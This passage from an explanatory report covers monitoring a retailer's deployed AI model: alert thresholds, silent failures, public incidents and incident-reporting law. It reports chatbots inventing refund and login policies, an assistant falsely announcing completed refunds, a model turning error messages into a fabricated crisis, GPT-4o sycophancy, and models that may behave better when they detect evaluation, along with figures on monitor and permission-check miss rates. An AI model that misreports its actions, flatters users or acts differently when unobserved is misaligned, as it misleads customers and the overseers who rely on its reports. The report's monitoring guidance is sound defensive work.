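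The stricter rule takes longer to raise an alarm. Suppose a fault gives the alarm an even chance of sounding each week. An alarm that needs one bad week takes two weeks on average to sound, and one that needs two bad weeks in a row takes six. Pooling several weeks of data also helps with small groups, but it mixes data from a new fault with data from before the fault began. Pooling four weeks of Spanish conversations lowers the rise needed from 20 points to 10, but three of the four weeks in the first pool would predate the fault.

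Scoring more conversations reduces both problems. If the retailer had a cheap judge score all 100,000, the alarm would respond to a rise of about 0.6 points, if that judge also had a net detection rate of 0.21. But with that many conversations, ordinary changes in business, such as a rush of returns after Christmas, will often move the number by more than three standard errors. The retailer should therefore base the threshold on how much the number has varied in past weeks, not on the formula alone.

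### Why people stop reading alerts

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if nobody reads the alerts. Security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organization in which about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. The survey suggests tracking the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision. The retailer could easily add this share to its dashboard, and a rise would be a good reason to remove some alerts.

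The best direct evidence on language-model applications comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code normally asks for permission before running certain commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

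Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so developers may be more careful in practice. But figures from real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to rarer, more substantial requests, though plans may also contain more to object to.

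Teams can reduce the number of alerts by having a slower, more careful check review each trigger before a person does. In Anthropic's two-stage check, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage, which reviews only what the first stage flags, cut that to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

If a second check worked equally well on the retailer's 1,089 triggers, it would leave reviewers about 127 to read, of which 80 (63%) would be real violations. It would also wrongly dismiss ten of the 90 real violations. That loss is probably worth accepting for alerts, since reviewers are more likely to read 127 entries properly than 1,089. It would be harder to justify for blocking, where each wrongly dismissed violation would reach a customer.

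### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the judge flags 62 of this week's 2,000 sampled conversations, or 3.1%, and this triggers an alert. One named person should be responsible for handling it, but many organizations have not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026), a vendor's account based on running its own assistant, describes sending the alert to the on-call engineer, who can reverse a harmful change. It doesn't report how many alerts turned out to be real.

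The owner's first job is to find out whether the judge has changed. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) likewise notes that errors in a factory's measuring instrument can change the number of false alarms even when the production process hasn't changed. The owner can run last week's 2,000 conversations through today's judge. If it still flags about 40 of them, the judge is probably not the cause.

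Someone who knows the refund procedure should then read the 62 flagged traces, which takes about two hours. About 40 flags are normal for a week, half of them false alarms and half familiar failures, so the reviewer should compare these traces with last week's and look for what is new. If most of the extra cases are false refund messages sent after an engineer shortened the assistant's instructions on Tuesday, the owner can restore the old instructions at once and investigate the wording later.

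Restoring the instructions doesn't help customers who have already received a false message. The corrected failure rate is (0.031 − 0.01) ÷ 0.21, or 10%, which means about 5,000 more failures than usual that week. The sample contains only a few of them, so the owner should check every refund message since Tuesday against the payment ledger and contact the customers whose refunds are missing.

Choosing a response before finding the cause can waste time. Elastic ships a ready-made alert for guardrail blocks, *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, with instructions to find out how the attacker got in and close that route. This is good advice during an attack, but if the blocks came from an engineer lowering a threshold, the responder would be looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

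If the guardrail is at fault, the fix also needs checking. At Uber, developers or security analysts review the errors, but their findings never change an active rule automatically. A revised rule must first pass tests on examples that nobody used to write it. It next runs on live traffic without blocking anything, then blocks messages in a limited rollout. An independent reviewer approves each activation, and if the new version does worse, the old one stays in force.

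#### What closes an alert

An empty search result is not enough reason to close an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language models that investigate security alerts and found that existing systems often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records. Each of the five existing systems got at least one empty result in 97 to 208 of the 225 investigations of real attacks. The study's own system got one in only ten investigations, but those ten included four of the seven attacks it missed. The retailer's reviewers could make the same mistake if the application had stopped storing refund results.

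The owner should close the refund alert only when the flag rate has returned to normal, someone has contacted the affected customers, and the failed conversations are in the test set for future releases. Grafana Labs describes a similar last step, in which low-scoring conversations are collected for a person or an agent to annotate and add to the tests. If the alert was a false alarm, the owner should record the cause, such as an edited rule, so the next person doesn't repeat the investigation. If nobody can find a cause, the alert should stay open, and the retailer should score a larger sample the following week.

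## Finding the failures that the automatic checks miss

Alerts can only lead engineers to failures that a check has flagged. The retailer can estimate what share of failures reaches a person by multiplying the shares that get through each step.

| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left, from 4,800 a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The application records the conversation | 95% | 4,560 |
| The sample includes it | 2% | 91 |
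| The judge flags it | 22% | 20 |
| Someone reads the flag | 50% | 10 |

Only about 0.2% of failures get through all four steps and surface. A failure that occurs in 4.8% of conversations still surfaces about ten times a week. But a failure that occurs only ten times a week surfaces about once a year, after affecting roughly 480 customers, and the person who reads that one case may take it for a one-off mistake.

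These inputs are assumptions, and the steps may not be independent. If the application fails to record conversations that it passes to another company's agent, and that agent makes more mistakes, the losses are worse than the table shows. The 22% is also an average over all kinds of failure. A judge might catch most wrong return windows but miss every forgotten request for store credit, and then this process would find none of those requests.

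| Change | Share of failures that reach a person | A failure with ten cases a week surfaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2% | Every 48 weeks |
| Staff read every flag | 0.4% | Every 24 weeks |
| The judge's recall rises to 90% | 0.9% | Every 12 weeks |
| The judge scores every recorded conversation | 10% | Every week |

Scoring everything helps most and costs little with a cheap judge, if that judge is as accurate. But staff would then have to spend about 32 hours a week reading about 950 flags, instead of reading 19. None of these changes helps with failures the judge can't detect.

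### Eight weeks of silent failures in one assistant

The most detailed account of how people eventually find such failures is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which describes 22 silent failures in one personal assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarizing notes and research papers, and sends the results through chat apps. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, but these showed no problem during most of the incidents.

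The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved a note under a filename that had a special meaning to the software. Every reply then turned into a code that the software deletes before sending, so users received nothing. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive were failing because the operating system denied them access. The operating system also blocked the tools that the operators used to investigate, so the tools returned empty output, which the operators took as a sign that nothing was wrong.

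Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| What hid the failure | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The live environment differed from the one used for development | 1 | A chat app folded up messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program expected three lines per item, so when the model left one out, users saw the wrong titles |
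| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| A model turned bad input into a false statement | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone skipped a setup step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

#### How error messages became a false report

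The false crisis report began with a nightly job that used a model to look for themes in about 290 notes.

1. A malformed character in one note corrupted a request to the model, and the server returned an error message.
2. The program printed the error to the same output that the next step read as the notes' content. Error messages therefore filled the place where summaries should have been.
3. A second model call received this text, with instructions to find connections between the notes.
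4. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Nothing crashed after the first step, and the final text read like any other digest. The most important fix was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate output. In another incident, the software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer.

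The same thing could happen to the retailer if its order database returned an error page and the application passed it to the model as order details. The model might tell the customer that the courier was having problems. A code rule could prevent this by checking each tool result before it reaches the model and rejecting any that isn't in the expected format.

#### Who noticed, and what the checks were good for

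A person noticed roughly 70% of the failures by looking at the output as a user would. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow or a missing analysis from the day before. Software tests found almost none, partly because the study would not have counted a failure as silent if a test had caught it early.

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the 827 governance checks mentioned above could have helped. The checks that existed before each incident would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. The checks added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 from recurring, though that count seems to include partial blocking.

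The checks were useful mainly against repeated failures, and only when they covered the general problem. After one program failed because of a missing import statement, the operators repaired that program, but two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others.

The study covers one personal assistant, and its two operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without independent raters. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper. The delays probably underestimate how long silent failures generally go undetected, because the study could not include failures that were still hidden when it ended.

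The 70% figure is even less likely to apply to the retailer. Wu owned the assistant, read its output regularly and knew what it should contain. No one at the retailer sees more than a tiny share of the conversations, and the customer with the broken kettle doesn't know what the payment system returned.

Older records from Microsoft, a much larger company, also show that people found many faults that monitors missed. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The generative-AI share is lower than Wu's at least partly because the records include outages and delays, which monitors detect well. Nearly half of the generative-AI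 services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since.

### Who noticed first in public cases

Public accounts from businesses rarely include enough detail to establish who noticed a failure first. These do.

| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light | Time until the company corrected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada, decided in February 2024 | A chatbot invented a rule about refunds on bereavement fares | The airline refused a customer's claim, and he took it to a tribunal | Not reported |
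| Cursor, April 2025 | A support bot invented a login policy | A customer posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit | Within days |
| Claude Code, from 4 March 2026 | A new default made the model reason less | Users complained | 34 days |
| Claude Code, from 26 March 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users complained | 15 days |
| Claude Code, from 16 April 2026 | An instruction to write less made its code worse | Users' complaints led to wider tests | 4 days |

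Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that the tribunal rejected this argument. The error was discovered only when Moffatt relied on the false rule. A dashboard that measured the tone or relevance of the chatbot's reply would not have detected it.

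A bug was logging Cursor customers out when they switched devices, and the company's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam", told them this was expected behavior under a new policy that did not exist. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers were already canceling subscriptions when a co-founder apologized on Reddit. The bot's explanation could also have delayed fixing the login bug, since customers who believed it had no reason to report a fault.

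The Claude Code case best shows why a company's own checks can fail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different users on different dates. The resulting complaints seemed vague and inconsistent, and were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. One change was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

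Noticing the problem was therefore only part of the delay. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported the complaints nine days earlier. The retailer could shorten such an investigation by storing the application's version and active experiments with each trace, then comparing complaints between versions. Anthropic has also decided to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

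#### Why public cases are a biased sample

No dashboard raised the first alarm in any of these cases, but dashboards may do so more often than these cases suggest. If a dashboard catches a fault in ten minutes, the company has no reason to announce it and no journalist is likely to hear of it. The Cursor case is in the public AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1039*, because customers complained publicly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

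The customers in these cases were also better than most at noticing faults. Cursor and Claude Code are tools for programmers, who can tell when code is bad and know where to complain. Fortune (2026) lists security professionals and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD among Claude Code's critics. Failures that no one sees directly are probably reported publicly even less often. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

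### Reading without a checklist

Wu's simplest and most productive method was a weekly 30-minute review in which the operator looked at the assistant's output as a user would and was not allowed to code. The operator considered alerts, delays, and how informative and well written the messages were. These reviews continued to find more silent failures than the automatic checks did.

At two minutes each, the retailer could read 15 random conversations in that time. There would be a 52% chance that at least one showed a failure that affects 4.8% of conversations, but only a 0.15% chance that any showed a failure that occurs ten times a week. Open-ended reading therefore mainly finds common problems that nobody thought to check for.

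The reviewer needs the full trace, as in the audit of the judge, but even that may not show a message that was never sent or a customer who gave up before starting a chat. To catch these failures, staff could sometimes act as customers on the public website, for example by ordering a kettle, returning it, and checking whether the refund reaches their card.

Wu also scheduled a language model to criticize the previous day's output once a day. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs, one of which led it to report that a complete text had been cut short. The retailer could use such a model to suggest conversations for people to read, but should not assume that the conversations it doesn't flag are free of failures.

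### Planting faults on purpose

The retailer can test every automatic check the way it tests its guardrail, by planting a failure and seeing whether the check catches it. Wu requires this test for every new check. When one new check missed a planted failure, the operators discovered that a misnamed field in a configuration file had caused 67 existing checks to run an empty program for months and pass every time.

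For the retailer, a planted failure could be a copy of the kettle conversation in which the refund tool returns "awaiting manager's approval" and the assistant announces a completed refund. Sending copies through the whole process would be slow, because only 0.2% would reach a person, or about one in 480. Testing the steps separately is much more efficient:

- To test recording, run 20 conversations from test accounts and check that each trace contains the refund result.
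- To test the judge, add 20 faulty conversations to the sample after selection. A judge with a recall of 22% has less than a 1% chance of missing all 20, so if it flags none, it is probably broken or unable to recognize that fault.
- To test the reviewers, add a few faulty conversations to their queue without telling them which ones.

The retailer should use test accounts for the planted cases so that no customer receives a false message, and it should leave those cases out of its reported failure rate.

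Planted faults are more useful for showing that a check doesn't work at all than for measuring how well it works. They are often easier to catch than natural faults, as the tests of grounding detectors showed, and they cover only faults that someone has imagined. Wu's operators tested their system with 16 planted faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weaknesses. After repairs, the system caught all 16, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a kind of fault nobody had suspected.

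### Estimating what two reviews both missed

The audit of the judge treated the reviewers' final labels as correct, but Meta found that reviewers miss failures too. If two people review the same conversations independently, a business can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures both missed.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 4,000 conversations. The first finds 40 failures and the second finds 50, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore caught 10 of the first reviewer's 40, or 25%. If the second reviewer caught 25% of all failures, the total is 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200. Together, the reviewers found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different failures, so they missed about 120.

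In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* failures with *m* in common:

estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1. It gives a total of 189, with a 95% interval from about 108 to 271, so the number unseen could be from about 30 to 190. Each reviewer would also need more than 130 hours to read 4,000 conversations.

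The bigger problem is that the reviewers may not be independent. If both find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. As an extreme example, suppose another 500 conversations contain false refund messages that neither reviewer can recognize because the traces lack the refund results. The reviewers would still find 40 and 50 failures, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 200.

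In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on a related problem, actions missing from agents' logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that forwarded two kinds of log. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. The table shows how Chapman's estimate performed in the 277 runs left after 23 were excluded.

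| Lists compared | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the true number | Typical width of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two logs, which lost records at the same time | 10 of 277 | 4 actions |
| The combined logs and a record of the final state | 250 of 277 | 24 actions |

The estimate from the two logs was too low by an average of 54 actions. Its narrow intervals made it look more precise than the better estimate, so an analyst could not have detected the error from the output. Theodoro studied one experimental system and counted actions rather than reviewers' findings, but using two people with the same checklist or two judges from the same model family could lead to the same kind of underestimate.

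The retailer should therefore make the two reviews as different as possible. One person could read conversations while a program compares the assistant's claims with the payment ledger. Both must still check for the same failure in the same conversations, and the estimate covers only failures that each could find. A small overlap between two careful reviews is good evidence that many failures remain. A large overlap is less informative, because it may mean only that both reviews miss the same kinds of failure.

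### Tendencies that single conversations rarely reveal

A person with the full trace and the firm's records could in principle recognize each of the failures described so far from one conversation. But some tendencies of a model appear only when someone compares many conversations or follows the same customers over time.

#### Flattery that customers like

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers' impressions.

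Users' ratings may have been part of the cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, which weakened the main training signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

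The retailer could have a similar problem if its assistant gives in to customers who insist. Each exception might look like reasonable generosity, and ratings would rise. A better test is to write pairs of conversations with the same facts, in which one customer asks for a late refund once and the other asks four times. If the assistant agrees much more often when the customer asks four times, persistence is changing its decisions. Someone has to suspect the tendency before they can write this test, so experienced reviewers' vague unease is worth taking seriously.

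#### Habits that show up in counts

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless tendency that was hard to notice. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the model's release, but the number of mentions didn't seem alarming at the time.

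The cause became clearer months later, when OpenAI split the conversations by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training that personality, and the habit had spread to other settings.

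The retailer could compare word frequencies before and after each change of model, and between groups of customers, without choosing the words in advance. A sudden rise in "unfortunately" or "store credit" might be worth investigating. Among thousands of words, some will change sharply in frequency by chance, so the retailer should check any surprising result on a second week's conversations. Counting words can't detect a tendency that the model expresses in different words each time.

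#### Slight bias across many customers

Suppose half of the retailer's 10,000 weekly refund conversations are with native speakers of English and half are with non-native speakers. If the assistant grants refunds to 80% of native speakers and 78% of non-native speakers with equally good claims, about 100 customers a week lose a refund because of how they write. A reviewer couldn't detect this from any single refusal, because the assistant also refuses some native speakers.

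To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, the retailer needs about 6,500 conversations from each group. Collecting them would take more than a year with a 2% sample, but less than two weeks if the retailer used the outcomes of all refund requests, which are already in its records. A difference could still have an innocent explanation, such as one group buying more items that customers can't return. The retailer could test for this by sending the assistant the same claims written in different styles of English.

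Complaints are unlikely to reveal this kind of harm. Rao and colleagues cite a question from earlier research about how incident reports could capture harm spread over thousands of people, which may be invisible in any one case. The retailer may also not know which group a customer belongs to, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk.

#### Slow influence

An assistant could also change what customers do over months, even if every message was accurate and polite. For example, it might mention store credit slightly more often than card refunds until regular customers stopped asking for their money back. Rao and colleagues report that delayed and diffuse effects require long-term tracking, which adds to the cost of monitoring, but they give no measurements of how common such effects are.

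The most convincing test would randomly assign customers to two versions of the assistant and compare their choices over several months. Without random assignment, the retailer couldn't separate the assistant's influence from changes in prices or the economy. The retailer would also have to link each customer's conversations to later purchases and keep those links for months, which conflicts with deleting data early. For most retailers, such a test is probably worthwhile only for a specific concern, such as the choice between credit and cash.

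#### Behavior that changes under observation

Testing becomes less reliable if a model behaves better when it expects to be watched. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated. They also cite researchers' warnings that a model could appear cooperative under observation and act differently when detection seems unlikely. These concerns are general and don't show how often models behave this way in businesses.

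To check whether the assistant behaves differently in tests, the retailer could remove personal details from real requests and replay them in its test system. If the assistant verifies customers' identities in 99% of test conversations but 94% of similar live ones, something about the setting is affecting its behavior. The cause may be ordinary, such as slower tools or longer conversations on the live system. To find out whether signs of a test affect the assistant, the retailer could run two versions of each test that differ only in those signs, such as an account named "Test User" or an order number that no real customer would have.

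Finding no difference would be inconclusive, because the model might treat both settings as tests or both as real. This is less of a problem for checks on the results of live conversations than for staged tests, because live checks cover what the assistant did for real customers. If it skips an identity check or announces a refund that never happened, the firm's records can show this even if the model treated the conversation as a test.

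## Passing findings to people outside the firm

Some failures are too rare for one business to recognize as a pattern. If a model makes a certain mistake in one of every million conversations, the retailer's assistant will make it about once every ten weeks. Across 200 firms of the same size, the mistake will happen about 20 times a week.

The firms have to notice the mistake before they can report it. The table uses the earlier estimates that about 0.2% of failures reach a person when a judge scores a 2% sample, and about 10% when it scores every recorded conversation.

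| | One retailer | 200 such firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 100,000 a week | 20 million a week |
| Cases of the mistake | One every 10 weeks | 20 a week |
| Cases that reach a person, 2% sample | One every 92 years | One every 24 weeks |
| Cases that reach a person, all conversations scored | One every 22 months | Two a week |

Even if every firm scored everything, about nine in ten would see the mistake at most once in a year and would probably treat it as a one-off. Anyone who received all their reports would have more than 100 examples to compare, or about 11 if only one firm in ten sent reports.

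Pooling cases works only if they have a common cause, such as the same version of a model. Each firm also has to report how many conversations it checked. Suppose 150 of the firms use one model and send 12 reports about it, while the other 50 use a second model and send eight. The second model has fewer reports but twice as many per firm.

### Reporting a fault to the model provider

The most useful party to tell about a fault in the model is usually the model provider, because a fix there reaches every deployer. In the kettle case, the provider has already received most of the evidence. The application sent it the approval note in the last model call, and the provider's servers produced the false reply. But the provider can't see the payment ledger, has no particular reason to examine this call among millions of others, and may have promised its business customers not to examine their calls.

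According to a 2024 index of developers' transparency, quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers find out and tell them. Providers can also study conversations in aggregate, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, but its creators acknowledge that it can't establish for certain what users intended. Grouping conversations by subject would also do little to separate false refund messages from true ones, as the retailer found with its own clustering.

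How far a provider can investigate by itself depends on its terms for business customers. The retailer should check its own contract for how long the provider stores inputs and replies, when the provider's staff may read them, and whether any account setting turns storage off, because these terms can differ between products and change over time. If the provider has deleted the conversation by the time a customer complains, or never stored it, the retailer's trace may be the only copy.

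A useful report doesn't have to include a real customer's conversation. The retailer can write an invented conversation with the same features, run it many times, and send the provider something like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version that replied, and the dates |
| Instructions | The part about refunds |
| Tool result | "Success; awaiting manager's approval" |
| Model's reply | "Your refund has been issued" |
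| Frequency in replays | 6 of 300 |
| Frequency in live traffic | 200 of 10,000 refund conversations, checked against the ledger |

If the model makes the mistake in 2% of replays, 150 replays have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Replays can also make a rare failure easier to study. If a mistake occurs in one of a million conversations because the circumstances that cause it are rare, an invented conversation that recreates them might trigger it every few attempts.

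The retailer should try the same conversation with a second model and with clearer instructions. If both models make the mistake and adding one sentence to the instructions prevents it, the retailer can fix the problem itself. The report also has to identify the right model, which is harder when an organization uses several, and more than 70% of the organizations in Datadog's data use three or more.

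Finding the right person to contact can be another problem. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. When frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, release a new model, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. That provision doesn't require them to reply or investigate.

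Some evidence suggests that reports from outside lead to fixes. For example, users' complaints prompted Anthropic to investigate Claude Code. But those were public complaints from programmers about a tool they used at work, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a retailer reports a problem privately.

Deployers also need information from providers, and many providers share little about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 companies recently studied by a Stanford University group that tracks AI companies' transparency regularly produced incident reports, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

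### What tooling vendors already collect

Deployers already send a lot of data outside the firm through their tracing software. Datadog, for example, counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March 2026. Given its error rates for that month, the data must have covered roughly 1.3 billion model calls. A fault that affected one call in a million would have occurred about 1,300 times.

Datadog's analysis could have found those 1,300 cases only if the calls returned errors, because it used metrics and metadata, such as status codes, and estimated token counts from character counts to avoid taking in sensitive data. A program can count rate-limit errors across firms because they have the same code, 429, at every firm, but there is no status code for an assistant telling a customer something false.

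The rate-limit figures show why pooling data from many deployers is useful. A deployer whose calls failed in February might have blamed its own code or an unusually busy week. Datadog could see that rate limits caused most of the errors across its customers, and concluded that providers' limited capacity was making agents less reliable. The error rates may not apply to other businesses, because Datadog's customers tend to be serious about software infrastructure and use cloud platforms more than most.

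Vendors could pool data on answer quality in a similar way if customers agreed to run a common check. Suppose 200 firms each used the same judge to score 2,000 conversations a week for false claims of completed actions, and sent the vendor only the totals and the model version. With 400,000 conversations, three standard errors would be 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.94 at one firm. If the judge's net detection rate were 0.21, the alarm would respond to a rise of about 0.3 points in the true failure rate, instead of 4.5. The vendor would have to compare each firm with its own past, because normal rates differ between businesses.

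The firms would also have to agree on what their records mean. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that agent logs with the same structure may not mean the same thing. At one firm, "success" from a refund tool might mean that the money has gone out, while at another it might mean only that the payment system accepted the request.

### Incident databases and researchers

Rao and colleagues list three public databases of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They cite a study that found each database uses its own criteria, so the totals aren't directly comparable. For example, one database might count 200 false refund messages as a single incident, while another might leave them out because nobody suffered serious harm.

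News coverage strongly influences which incidents become known, so the databases are better for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. The retailer could search them for failures of other customer-service assistants and plant the same faults in its own tests. Its false refund messages would probably appear in the databases only if a customer's story attracted attention.

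Some deployers, including Meta, Nubank, Pinterest and Uber, have published their own findings. Other deployers can use the methods and error rates in these studies. But companies choose what to publish, so the studies are not a representative sample, and outsiders usually can't check the results against the underlying conversations.

Researchers can do some of this checking with public datasets such as WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and deployed chatbots. But these conversations don't come with a firm's order and payment records, so researchers can't use them to check whether an agent issued a refund. Benchmarks such as TRAIL and Who&When include agents' individual steps, but from test tasks rather than work with customers. To study false success in real businesses, researchers would need the conversation, the tool results and the firm's own record of what happened.

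Few firms would want to release all of that. Even conversations without payment records can be hard to make safe for publication. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations that found sexually explicit storytelling and other sensitive material, most of which software for detecting personal information missed. So the retailer couldn't rely on such software alone before publishing its customers' messages. It could instead let researchers run their analysis on the retailer's systems and take away only the results.

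### What experts told NIST about sharing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao and colleagues, also examines why firms share so little. It came out on 9 March 2026, according to NIST's *New Report*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in spring 2025 for federal staff and outside experts, including model developers, deployers and independent evaluators. The center also reviewed published research, starting with 23 papers and expanding to 87 by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted participants' comments by theme.

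Rao and colleagues describe information sharing as immature. Participants asked what information should pass between model developers and deployers, and under what circumstances. Rao and colleagues also reviewed papers that describe similar problems, including the lack of a central body to receive reports and of a clear definition of "AI incident".

Incentives were another common concern. Participants said much of the relevant information is proprietary and some organizations benefit from keeping it private. One said firms have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. The retailer has a similar problem. If it reports a fault in a model, competitors that use the same model benefit from the fix, but the retailer pays for the investigation and risks bad publicity.

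Privacy obligations can prevent a firm from sharing findings even when it is willing. One paper in the review notes that logs may contain personal data that a firm can't legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. For example, a company that runs assistants for 500 merchants might find the same failure at 40 of them but have contracts that forbid it from showing the merchants' conversations to the model provider. Removing names may not be enough, since another paper warns that the times and details of an agent's actions in an incident report could help someone identify the user.

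These findings are mostly opinions. Participants are anonymous, the quotations come from notes, and the study doesn't measure how often firms share findings. The workshops also took place before California passed its reporting law. But several of the main obstacles also appear in published research, which makes it more likely that they are real. Rao and colleagues document these problems for others to work on and do not set up a reporting channel.

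### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules, but it uses some of this report's terms differently. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a "provider" can be a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that built its own assistant would probably be both provider and deployer. Here, "supplier" means the provider of a whole system, and "model provider" still means the company that trained the model.

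The main duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the obligations of those who use such systems, four of which concern monitoring:

- Monitor the system in line with the supplier's instructions.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them and no other law provides otherwise.
- If following the instructions may still create a risk as the Act defines it, tell the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.
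- After a serious incident, immediately tell the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties don't require the deployer to tell the model provider, unless the provider also supplied the system. A shop could report an incident to the software firm that sold it the assistant, and the company whose model caused the fault might never hear about it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is usually 15 days after the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier that doesn't yet have all the facts can send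 an incomplete report first.

The reporting deadline runs from the time somebody notices the failure. A failure can go unnoticed for months, so a firm with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors carefully.

Article 73 could also affect how engineers respond to an alert. The supplier of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The retailer's assistant isn't subject to this rule, so its engineers can restore the old instructions at once. A supplier that is subject to the rule should take legal advice before making such a change, and any engineer should save a copy of the faulty version first.

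#### When the rules apply

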